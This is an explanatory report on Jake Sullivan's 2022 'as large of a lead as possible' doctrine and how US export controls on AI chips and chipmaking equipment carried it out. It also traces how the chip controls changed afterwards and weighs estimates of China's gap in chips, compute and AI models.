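# Jake Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible" doctrine on chips and AI

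## The two-generation practice and the 2022 speech that ended it

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to US President Joe Biden, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" over its competitors in certain foundational technologies, and gave advanced computer chips as his example. Commentators soon called this position the Sullivan doctrine. It broke with a rule of thumb roughly two decades old, under which American officials tried to keep China's chip industry about two generations behind the best in the world and approved most sales that preserved that gap. Three weeks after the speech the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and the tools for making them.

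### Chips, compute and export controls

A chip, or semiconductor, is a small piece of silicon that carries microscopic electronic circuits. Logic chips perform calculations on data held in memory chips. The smaller the features of a circuit, the more components fit on one chip and the more powerful it becomes. The industry traditionally counts this progress in generations. For example, a reduction in feature size from 0.35 to 0.25 micron (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre) is one generation.

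Compute is the processing power available to train and run AI systems. To train a large model, a computer performs a vast number of multiplications and additions, adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, and repeats the cycle. No single chip could finish in a useful time, so developers split the work among thousands of logic chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and need many more to serve the finished model to users. Older chips can do the same arithmetic, but they are slower and use more electricity for the same result, so a developer who has only old chips must buy, power and connect far more of them. Fast memory also matters, because a processor does no work while it waits for data.

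An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to sell or transfer an item or technology abroad. The Commerce Department runs the American controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and the Departments of Defense and State help review licence applications. Dual-use goods include advanced chips and the machines that make them. Licences often carry conditions. For example, a Chinese factory that buys a controlled machine may have to accept limits on which chips it makes with the machine and who may buy those chips.

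### Two generations behind

The fullest public record of the older practice is *Export Controls* (2002), a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. In March 2001 the Commerce under secretary for export administration and a senior Defense official told GAO that the government used licences for chipmaking equipment to keep Chinese manufacturers at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the commercial state of the art. Sullivan later called this kind of approach a "sliding scale". Officials wanted the gap to stay constant, so each time the leading factories advanced a step, the technology that China could buy did too.

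The two-generation practice was unwritten. Under the regulations, which contained nothing about generations, officials were to approve most export license applications for China and hold back only items that would contribute directly and significantly to fields such as electronic warfare, intelligence gathering and air superiority.

When GAO circulated a draft, Commerce, Defense and State denied that a two-generation gap was the goal of US policy and said they reviewed each application case by case. GAO stood by its finding, with good reason. The under secretary had confirmed the practice again in January 2002, after leaving office, and people in the industry knew of it. Commerce also wrote, in the same comments as its denial, that it limited certain equipment exports to two generations behind the state of the art. The practice existed, but as a habit of licensing officials. Congress could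 not hold the agencies to it, and exporters complained that they could not tell why some sales were approved and others were not.

GAO also measured whether the practice worked, by comparing the smallest features that factories in each country could produce.

| Year | China (micron) | United States (micron) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | 5 | 1 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
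| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The last four American figures, 0.35, 0.25, 0.18 and 0.13 micron, are successive generations. In 1999 the best Chinese factories worked at 0.35 micron and the best American ones at 0.18, which was the two-generation gap that officials said they wanted. By 2001 the best American factories had reached 0.13 and the best Chinese ones 0.18, so the gap had narrowed to one generation.

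The practice had therefore failed by its own measure. The Defense Department disputed this, citing a Chinese company's press release and a study by the think tank RAND. GAO replied that the RAND study relied on data from 1997, whereas GAO had collected its own from Chinese manufacturers in 2001. GAO's evidence was more recent, although some of its latest figures were estimates.

One reason is that the United States refused very little. Between fiscal years 1997 and 2000 it reviewed almost $1.6 billion worth of licences for chipmaking equipment and materials for China and denied about half a per cent by value. In five years, American officials had never checked how a Chinese buyer was using licensed chipmaking equipment.

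The refusals that did happen achieved little, because other countries sold the same things. In 1998 the Commerce Department stopped Emcore, a New Jersey company, from selling a Chinese research institute a machine that can make chips for missiles and satellites. Aixtron, a German company, sold the institute an equivalent machine. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 33 countries coordinated their export controls, gave no member a veto over another's sales, and the United States was the only member concerned about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment.

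A deeper problem was that the two-generation line had no obvious connection to military strength. GAO noted in 2002 that the F-22, then the newest American fighter, relied on a processor with features of 0.8 micron. Chinese factories could already make chips at least four generations more advanced. A weapon needs a chip that is good enough for its task, and its designers choose that chip years before the weapon enters service. A developer training an AI model, by contrast, can nearly always use more processing power. This difference helps explain why a gap that meant little for fighters could look much more valuable twenty years later.

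GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) found China still about one generation behind, at 65 nanometres (0.065 micron) against 45. Years later, *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found that the United States controlled exports of specific chip technologies to all Chinese buyers and still approved most licences, although by then it had begun to tighten.

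Despite this record, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) endorsed the two-generation standard in March 2021. Congress had chartered NSCAI as a temporary body, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. NSCAI's *Final Report* urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in state-of-the-art microelectronics. A Reuters story, published in The Financial Express as *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, described this as turning a longstanding regulatory practice into formal policy.

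To address the problem of foreign suppliers, NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan adopt a common presumption of denial for the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Officials would refuse applications to export these machines unless there was a strong reason to approve them. The machines are a chokepoint because no advanced chip factory can do without them and only a handful of companies can supply them.

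The American government had already moved in this direction in 2019, when it pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of one such machine to a Chinese chipmaker. But the commissioners also warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could substantially damage America's own chip industry. They wrote in their draft executive order that the purpose of controls was to slow competitors, "not stop them in their tracks".

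### The speech of September 2022

Eighteen months later, Sullivan rejected the two-generation standard at an event hosted by the commission's successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit founded in October 2021. According to its staff page, SCSP is chaired by Schmidt, with the commission's former executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, as president, and the commission's chief of staff and general counsel moved there too.

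Most of the speech had nothing to do with denying chips to anyone. In the text that the White House published, Sullivan set out a technology strategy with four pillars:

- investment in American science and technology, including the $52 billion that the CHIPS Act had just provided for semiconductors
- the training and recruitment of scientists and engineers
- the protection of American technology
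- cooperation with allies

Sullivan expected about eighty per cent of success to depend on twenty per cent of technologies, and he picked out three families of them. These were computing, in which he included microelectronics, quantum information systems and artificial intelligence, along with biotechnology and clean energy. He called all three "force multipliers" and said leadership in each was a national security imperative.

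Sullivan set out the doctrine in a few lines under the third pillar. He said the government had to revisit its longstanding premise of maintaining "relative" advantages over competitors in certain key technologies. Under the earlier "sliding scale" approach, it was enough to stay "only a couple of generations ahead", but he said the strategic environment had changed. Because certain technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips" are foundational, he said, the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

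Officials could check whether China was two generations behind, as GAO did, and so tell whether the old target had been met. The new aim, a lead "as large as possible," has no such test. The sliding scale worked by releasing older technology as the frontier advanced, and the new aim gives no reason to do that. It also leaves open how much the United States should accept in lost sales or friction with allies to extend its lead. Sullivan promised to consult industry and to tailor measures to national security concerns, but he offered no rule for weighing industry's interests against those concerns.

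Criticism of the old standard also came from outside the administration. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) later argued that a policy of innovating faster and staying a generation or two ahead "will fail on its own", because China subsidises its industry so heavily and acquires so much foreign technology through theft or pressure. A two-generation lead is also harder to keep when new generations arrive more slowly, because a follower has more time to catch up. SCSP's *National Action Plan for U.S. Advantage in Advanced Compute and Microelectronics* (2023) described Moore's Law, the prediction that available computing power would double every two years, as breaking down.

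Sullivan's passage about the lead refers to chips and unnamed competitors, but does not mention artificial intelligence or China. Elsewhere in the speech, he named AI as a technology to lead in only once, in the list of computing technologies. His only other mentions of it were in the name of the old commission and in a remark about a proposed national research facility.

Sullivan then turned to Russia. Earlier that year, after the invasion of Ukraine, the United States and its allies had imposed what he called the most stringent technology restrictions ever placed on a major economy. He said these had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls can be "more than just a preventative tool" and that, if robust, durable and comprehensive, they can impose costs on adversaries and over time even degrade their battlefield capabilities.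 This goes well beyond the commission's idea of slowing a competitor down.

Russia is a weak precedent for the doctrine, though. Many allies joined a broad cut-off of a country at war, which showed that shortages can hurt an army. That is little evidence of whether selective controls can preserve a lead over a country with its own large chip industry.

### What was new about it

Kevin Wolf, a lawyer who had earlier helped run export controls at the Commerce Department, called the speech "transformational" in an interview published days after the department issued its new rules (Schneider and Zhang 2022, *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*). Many of the affected companies were his clients, but he thought the change was a direct response to a real problem.

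In Wolf's account, Cold War export controls had a broad strategic purpose that fell away afterwards. Under the system that developed around the Wassenaar Arrangement from 1996, governments controlled items because of an identifiable link to nuclear, chemical, biological or conventional weapons. Officials would ask, for example, whether a chip could withstand radiation or whether a component worked at a frequency used in military radar. In 2018 Congress told the agencies to look for "emerging and foundational" technologies outside this system, but it did not define national security for that purpose. Neither the Trump administration nor, at first, the Biden administration supplied a definition. Wolf thought Sullivan had now done so.

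The new justification is less direct. It holds that a modern military needs an economy with advanced computing, which needs advanced chips, which in turn need specialised equipment, software and skilled people. On this reasoning, the government may control any of these, even when a product's buyers are overwhelmingly civilian, as Wolf said was true of the items in the new rules. The control rests on the technology's broad strategic value, so officials no longer have to show that a particular chip will end up in a particular missile.

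Wolf's contrast describes the written rules better than it describes what officials did. The practice GAO uncovered in 2001 had already aimed at the level of China's whole chip industry rather than at particular weapons. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* had also recommended that controls slow competitors' efforts to build their own industries in sensitive technologies. Sullivan's contribution was to state the strategic purpose openly, from the White House, and to remove its two-generation limit.

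Sullivan later explained the link to AI in an early 2026 interview with Bob Davis of The Wire China. He said that even in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the administration was convinced that AI would transform "basically everything" and that compute was central to gaining an advantage in it. He said a significant lead in compute would help the United States sustain and extend its lead in AI, above all for national security. The theory for deciding what to sell was "don't just go one generation behind". He denied that this had ever meant a general refusal to sell technology to China.

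This explanation came after the fact from a man defending his record, and the 2022 text does not state it explicitly. It is consistent with the text, though, because Sullivan had listed AI beside microelectronics, and developers need logic and memory chips to train large models. Firmer evidence would have to come from which chips the government then chose to restrict.

Sullivan also told Davis that he does not use the phrase "Sullivan doctrine" himself. Davis's introduction to the interview describes the doctrine as an effort to stay "several generations ahead" of China, which is closer to the standard Sullivan rejected than to the one he announced.

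## How the October 2022 export controls carried out the doctrine

The government began restricting exports of AI chips three weeks before Sullivan's speech. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, that the company would need a licence to sell its A100 chip and forthcoming H100 to China or Russia, according to Nvidia's account, reproduced in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. Nvidia filed its disclosure on 31 August, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (McGregor, 2022) reported restrictions on both Nvidia and its rival AMD on 1 September.

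The order to Nvidia came in an "is informed" letter. Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022) describes such letters as a rarely used way to impose a licence requirement on a company because of the risk of military use. Converge Digest's *US Blocks Shipments of NVIDIA's A100* reported that the letter also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. So a fixed performance limit already existed in outline before Sullivan announced the doctrine on 16 September.

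The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the full rules on 7 October. Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran BIS, explained them three weeks later at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), he said his staff had worked on the rules for a while and that the timing "just worked out", so Sullivan, in his speech, was giving the public reason for a policy already under way.

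In September the policy looked self-defeating to many critics. Nvidia had about 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China, so they expected a ban on its best chips to give Chinese designers the customers they had lacked. Gregory Allen found this reasoning sound in *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. But he thought the September ban was only part of the policy, since the October rules also restricted chip-design software, chipmaking machines and the components of those machines.

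### AI chips

The numerical limits in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) are these:

| What the rule measures | Limit |
| --- | --- |
| AI chip: processing performance | 4,800 or more (trillions of operations per second × bits per operation) |
| AI chip: data transfer to and from other chips | 600 gigabytes per second or more |
| Factory making logic chips | 16/14 nanometres or less, or any non-planar transistor |
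| Factory making DRAM (short-term memory) | 18 nanometres half-pitch or less |
| Factory making NAND (long-term storage) | 128 layers or more |

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, one on processing speed and one on data transfer. The speed score was the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. A chip performing 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scored 4,800, as did one performing 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The data-transfer limit separated chips for large data centres from chips for single machines. Training a large AI model requires both fast arithmetic and fast links between thousands of processors, while a games console needs only the fast arithmetic.

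This choice of limits supports Sullivan's later claim that the administration was already thinking about AI in 2022. The rule's preamble also supports it, since it cites weapons design, surveillance and China's stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

Officials would review licence applications for exports to China under a presumption of denial, whoever the buyer was. Earlier controls had tried to separate military buyers from civilian ones. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, but one of them, the National University of Defense Technology, kept building machines with the newest Xeons, which it got through shell companies. In principle, a limit on the whole country closed that route.

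Buyers could also try to assemble a powerful machine from weaker chips. To prevent this, BIS required a licence for many of these chips if the seller knew they would go into a Chinese supercomputer. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second within 41,600 cubic feet.

American companies design the best AI chips, but factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. A control on goods leaving the United States would have missed most of the trade, so BIS relied on the foreign direct product rule. The rule extends American export law to a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology or software, or if the factory or a major piece of its equipment is a product of American technology. The October version applied to any chip above the limits when the seller knew it was going to China.

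Rasser and Wolf (2022) point out in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* that every chip factory in the world uses some American equipment, so every such chip fell under the rule. A manufacturer that ignored the rule risked losing access to American machines.

### Chip-design software

Chips can have billions of transistors, too many to lay out by hand, so engineers use electronic design automation software. The three leading suppliers, Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics, are all based in the United States, although Siemens of Germany owns Mentor.

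The October rule required a licence to send China software specially designed for developing chips above the limits. Because a Chinese company might already own such software or use a pirated copy, BIS also restricted what it could do with the finished design. If a Chinese designer sent the design for an advanced AI chip to TSMC, the large Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC needed an American licence to make the chip and ship it to China. The designer also needed an American licence to send the production technology out of China if it had developed that technology with American software.

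For 28 Chinese organisations that BIS linked to supercomputing and the military, the restriction also covered chips well below the AI chip limits. Allen says these organisations could no longer have chips of any type made abroad.

BIS had tried this method on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. An early ban on direct American sales failed because Huawei could still buy advanced chips from factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Washington then applied a foreign direct product rule to Huawei alone, and Allen says this forced the company's chip-design arm out of the market for several years. The October rules extended the method to every Chinese designer of advanced AI chips.

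### Chipmaking equipment

Chinese designers could still use domestic factories, so BIS restricted the machines those factories need. It listed eleven kinds of deposition equipment, which lay down thin films of metals such as cobalt and tungsten, and required a licence to send them to anyone in China. Estevez said only American companies made these machines.

A broader control applied to factories above the limits in the table. Exporters needed a licence to send such a factory any item subject to American export law, however ordinary, if they knew the factory would use it to develop or produce chips. Exporters who did not know what a factory made still needed a licence for a long list of chipmaking goods. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while officials would judge those for American and allied companies' factories in China case by case.

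BIS also required American citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before supplying or servicing equipment for the advanced factories, even equipment with no American content. It based this rule on an existing power to stop Americans from supporting weapons of mass destruction. The restriction on servicing mattered immediately because many of the machines need maintenance every couple of days, according to Sheehan (2022) in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*.

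The equipment controls had a large gap because BIS did not apply the foreign direct product rule to foreign-made machines, and foreign engineers working for foreign companies could still service the machines China already had. Rasser and Wolf thought Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International of the Netherlands could build substitutes for the listed machines within months. Estevez called the American controls a "down payment" that would show allies the United States was willing to lose sales too. Japan and the Netherlands announced their own controls in 2023.

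### Equipment components

China could also try to build its own chipmaking equipment, so BIS required a licence for any item under American export law that an exporter knew would be used to develop or produce such equipment in China. This clause had no 14-nanometre limit and therefore covered parts for fairly ordinary machines as well as for the most advanced ones.

Sheehan explains that this control was so important to the plan because a ban on chips and tools would give Chinese companies a reason to work together. Chip designers, factories and toolmakers improve by working together and refining one another's products. Chinese companies had little reason to do this while they could buy from better foreign partners, which kept them dependent. The ban would end that dependence. By also cutting off components and American expertise, the administration was betting that Chinese companies would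 lose more than they gained from cooperating.

The controls depended on other countries continuing to use American technology. Industry insiders estimated that a foreign company could build a factory free of the American restrictions in four to six years. Sheehan recalls that after Washington restricted satellite exports, the American share of the satellite market fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent a decade later. Estevez replied that if allied governments adopted similar controls, the United States would not need to apply its rule to their companies, and those companies would have no reason to design out American parts. That does not help much with allies that would rather keep selling to China.

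### A fixed limit instead of a sliding one

The controls set chip limits as absolute numbers that don't depend on the best chip on the market. Under the old approach, the limits would have risen as the best chips improved.

Suppose the best chip doubles in performance every *d* years, and each doubling counts as one generation. If China may buy only chips at least two generations old, the best chip always has four times the performance of the best one China may buy. If the limit is instead fixed at today's best chip, the ratio after *t* years is 2^(*t*/*d*), which rises from 1 to 4 in 2*d* years and keeps growing.

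The last column uses a measured growth rate. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) studied chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found that performance on 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years.

| Years after the limit is set | Two-generation rule | Fixed limit, *d* = 2 | Fixed limit, *d* = 1.43 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
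| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 48 |

A fixed limit is therefore looser at first and much stricter later. At the measured rate of chip improvement, it becomes stricter than the two-generation rule in just under three years. The actual limit began somewhat tighter than in the illustration, because it was set near the A100's level and Nvidia released the much better H100 the same month. The eight-year figure also assumes that chips keep improving at the same pace, which is not guaranteed.

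Paul Scharre of CNAS asked Estevez whether the limit would move on a sliding scale or stay fixed. Estevez called it a floor and said he expected "to be standing on that floor". He also said, citing Sullivan, that the United States was no longer trying to keep two generations ahead and was "now just trying to keep ahead". His answer about the floor is good evidence of what the administration intended in 2022, but it was not binding, and BIS could change the numbers by publishing a new rule.

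### Preserving a lead or pushing China back

A fixed limit can increase a lead without setting back the country behind. Allen argued that the equipment rules went further and were meant to "actively degrade China's technological maturity below its current level".

Allen's main example was SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips. By his account, SMIC had begun mass production at 14 nanometres that year, eight years after Intel. The October rules cut off all Chinese factories from new advanced machines, and cut off SMIC's 14-nanometre plant from older, simpler equipment as well. Allen concluded that the US government wanted to put that production line out of business, along with the most advanced lines of YMTC, a Chinese maker of NAND memory. Matthew Reynolds, in CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*, also thought the rules were meant to degrade China's existing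 capabilities.

Rasser and Wolf described the main goal more mildly, as freezing China's logic chipmaking short of the 16/14-nanometre level. But SMIC had already reached that level, so a freeze below it meant going backwards. The rule's text supports Allen's reading as well. BIS could have stopped further progress by refusing only newer machines, but it also refused ordinary supplies and repairs to plants already running.

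Allen's argument holds only for those advanced plants. Estevez said the rules did not impede production of chips at 28 nanometres and above, which go into products like washing machines, and he denied that the aim was to damage China's economy. Estevez later described more modest results than Allen had forecast. In Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race With Relaxed US Controls* (2026), he said that the tool controls had impaired China's ability to make cutting-edge chips at scale and that the Chinese were "a couple of generations behind".

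### "Small yard, high fence"

Sullivan's description of the policy suggests restraint. In July 2023, he said the United States did not want to end all trade with China, but wanted a "high fence" around a "small yard" of technologies that matter for national security (Fortune, *China export controls on chip metals self-defeating, says Jake Sullivan*, 2023). In October 2024, he said the yard was still small and the administration was not looking to expand it "needlessly" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

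In the early 2026 interview with The Wire China, Bob Davis asked Sullivan how a small yard could fit with "as large a lead as possible". Sullivan answered that the controls were strict but narrow. They blocked a small set of high-end chips and tools, and China could still buy many other chips for games, consumer electronics and other commercial uses.

He also argued that the small yard would discourage harsh retaliation by showing Beijing that Washington could escalate but was choosing not to. In his view this worked, because China responded with manageable restrictions on materials such as gallium and germanium.

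A "small yard" is compatible in principle with "as large of a lead as possible." The small yard limits which technologies the government controls, while the doctrine sets how far ahead the United States tries to stay in them. The country can seek the largest possible lead in AI chips and still sell China chips for airbags.

In practice the doctrine expands the "small yard" of restricted technologies, because a lead in AI chips depends on the machines that make them, and those machines depend on thousands of parts. The component clause already covered equipment for older kinds of chip, so Sullivan's description of "exquisite high-end technologies" fits the chip limits better than the whole rule. Fixed numerical limits also expand the yard over time, since a limit that covers only the best chips in one year will cover much more ordinary ones a decade later. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the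 “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the controls have gradually widened to cover large parts of the chip and advanced computing industries.

### Redesigned chips and revised rules

The controls applied only to chips that reached both limits. To keep selling in China, Nvidia soon made versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links to other chips, called the A800 and H800. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the underlying chips as basically identical to the originals. The H800 also had reduced 64-bit performance, which matters much more for scientific simulation than for AI.

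This exposed a serious flaw in the first rule. The rule capped how fast Chinese buyers could link their most powerful chips, but a chip with slow enough links could have any amount of processing power, so the fixed limit in the illustration did not really exist yet. Engineers could also work around slow links with better software, as the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly did with a few thousand H800s.

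BIS replaced the test on 17 October 2023. It dropped the data-transfer limit, so a score of 4,800 for "total processing performance" was enough on its own to require a licence. It also added a limit on performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of only 1,600 came under the strictest controls if its density was 5.92 or more (an area of about 270 square millimetres or less). This made it harder to get around the rule by selling many small, powerful chips for a buyer to combine. A second tier covered some chips with lower scores or densities. Chips that scored below 4,800 and were not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt from the new limits, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*.

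Del Sozzo and colleagues compared Nvidia's best chip in 2025 with the best one it could have sold to China under each set of limits. Nvidia's best chip had 3.54 times the processing score of the best chip allowed under the 2022 limits, and 23.6 times that of the best chip allowed under the stricter ones. (They attribute the stricter limits to a January 2025 rule, but BIS had introduced them in October 2023.) The ratio returned to 3.54 when the government later approved sales of another chip, the H200.

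Nvidia redesigned its chips again, and the resulting H20 stayed within the new processing limits, which did not cover memory size or speed. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory used in AI chips, if it carried more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its package. This mainly threatened Chinese companies that needed to import memory for their own AI chips. The restriction did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so it did not affect the H20. In April 2025 Nvidia revealed that it would need a licence for the H20 too, Fortune (2025) reported.

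Under Biden, the limits tightened, whereas the old sliding scale had loosened them over time. BIS kept the 4,800 threshold and added further restrictions below it.

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS issued its widest rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It extended license requirements for advanced chips to most of the world, exempted close allies, and capped how much computing power many other countries could import. One purpose was to stop Chinese companies from obtaining the chips through third countries. In May 2025, just before most of its requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the framework. The earlier limits on sales to China remained in force.

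## How large the lead became and what weakened it

Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much AI computing power in 2026 as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. By most estimates, the United States has five to nine times as much computing power as China. The best American AI models are six to nine months ahead of China's. Politicians and journalists call all of these "the lead", although a country can be far ahead in one and only slightly ahead in another.

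### Making chips

The gap is widest in chip production. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia roughly 6 million. They put the performance of Huawei's Ascend 950 at about a seventh of that of Nvidia's B300. Together, these estimates give Huawei's chips about 4 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. The Ascend 950 is also slower than the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, so they judged Huawei to be about four years behind.

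Sullivan used almost the same number at Harvard on 5 October 2026. He said China produced about four per cent as many chips as Nvidia, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). That figure is about right for computing power but far too low as a count of chips, because Huawei alone makes about a quarter as many as Nvidia. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites lower estimates, which put Huawei's 2026 output at about 1 to 2 per cent of American output.

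Export controls explain much of this gap. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and so cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC does for Nvidia. Somala and Bye do not expect Chinese-made machines to take their place until after 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by making larger chips and joining 8,192 of them in a single system, whereas Nvidia joins 72 in a rack. It also plans to stack layers of circuits starting in 2030, but Nvidia will reportedly do that in 2028. Somala and Bye therefore expect Huawei to remain around four years behind through 2030.

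### Compute available

Besides Chinese chips, Chinese developers use stocks of Nvidia chips that they bought legally, smuggled Nvidia chips, and computing power rented in data centres abroad (known as remote access). Blablová and Rahman, in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied primarily on Nvidia. China's gap in computing power is therefore much smaller than its gap in chip production.

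Nobody has a full count. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* used a ratio of five to one. Dan Wang's *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, 2026) gave roughly seven to one in November, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) gave nine to one in October.

Sullivan's Harvard figure is the outlier. He said smuggling and remote access raised China's effective share from four per cent to nearly 40. If he meant 40 per cent of Nvidia's output, the ratio would be only 2.5 to one. He may have been comparing China's supply with Nvidia's yearly production, whereas the other estimates compare everything each country can use. The Crimson's account doesn't explain how he reached the figure, so it is better evidence that foreign chips matter a great deal than of how much they matter.

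Satellite images offer a more direct check on one site. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI in November. They counted and measured the cooling units on its buildings to calculate how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated that four buildings had 286 megawatts of power for computing equipment. They inferred which chips were inside from Huawei's sales over time. Three of the buildings were running, with computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s (90 per cent confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000).

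Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch's search of Chinese sites found only two others that seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The comparison excludes any capacity Chinese companies rent overseas, so it doesn't establish the ratio between the two countries' total capacity, but it does show that no data centre in China is close in size to the largest American one.

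### The best AI models

American models are ahead by months. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match an American model's score. Since 2023 the delay has averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own benchmarks in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In October, Sullivan put the lead at "in the order of six months or so".

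These numbers are compatible, given how rough the method is. Developers release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analyst can measure back to the American model just above or just below the Chinese one, or fit a smooth curve through all the models, and each choice gives a different delay. CAISI also compared only publicly released models, so any stronger model that a company kept private would change the result.

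Some reports say the gap has nearly closed. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) put it at 2.7 per cent, citing Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated the two sides' models at parity, but rated the United States and its allies dominant in chips and cloud computing.

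How close China looks depends heavily on the task. A small percentage gap can hide a real lag, because good models all score near the top of an easy test. Harder tests spread them out. In a British and American test of hacking ability, China's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

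### Why seven times the compute buys only months

If one side has *R* times as much compute behind its best models as the other, and compute grows *g*-fold each year on both sides, the follower reaches the leader's present level after log *R* / log *g* years. With *R* = 7 and *g* = 4, that takes about 17 months.

Better methods shorten the delay. If they cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, and both sides learn of them at the same time, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the delay falls to about nine months. These growth rates are only illustrative, but they show that a sevenfold gap in compute is consistent with a lag of well under a year.

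Both countries also divide their chips among many users, AI Futures Project points out, so a Chinese company that concentrates its resources can trail an American rival by less than China trails the United States in total compute. A company that is behind can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a shortcut called distillation. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, wants the American government to disrupt distillation and tighten the chip controls.

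In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan blamed Chinese companies' shortage of compute on a lack of capital as well as on the controls. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. AI Futures Project estimates that sanctions make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, which is a serious handicap but not enough by itself to explain a sevenfold gap in compute.

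A lag of a few months also understates the value of extra compute. A country with more chips can run more copies of a model, whether or not the model is better. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that this was the real American advantage, because a country with ten times the compute could have ten times as many AI workers. Parrack adds that some of those AI workers would do AI research, so the advantage should lead to better models as AI does more of the research. If that is right, the model gap could widen later, even though it has been fairly steady since 2023.

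### Selling chips below the frontier

The Trump administration weakened the doctrine by approving chip sales to China. In April 2025 it had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 by requiring a licence, but in July it said it would grant licences. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, had opposed H20 sales because three Chinese firms had ordered over 1.3 million of the chips, enough to more than double China's stock. The orders were worth more than $16 billion. By October the government had approved only limited quantities, according to IFP (2025).

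In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the far more powerful H200. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, one behind the Blackwell chips that American developers were then buying. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Applicants had to certify that the exports would not reduce supply for American customers, but IFP noted that BIS gave no method for checking this. These changes moved policy back towards the sliding scale, with a gap of one generation instead of two.

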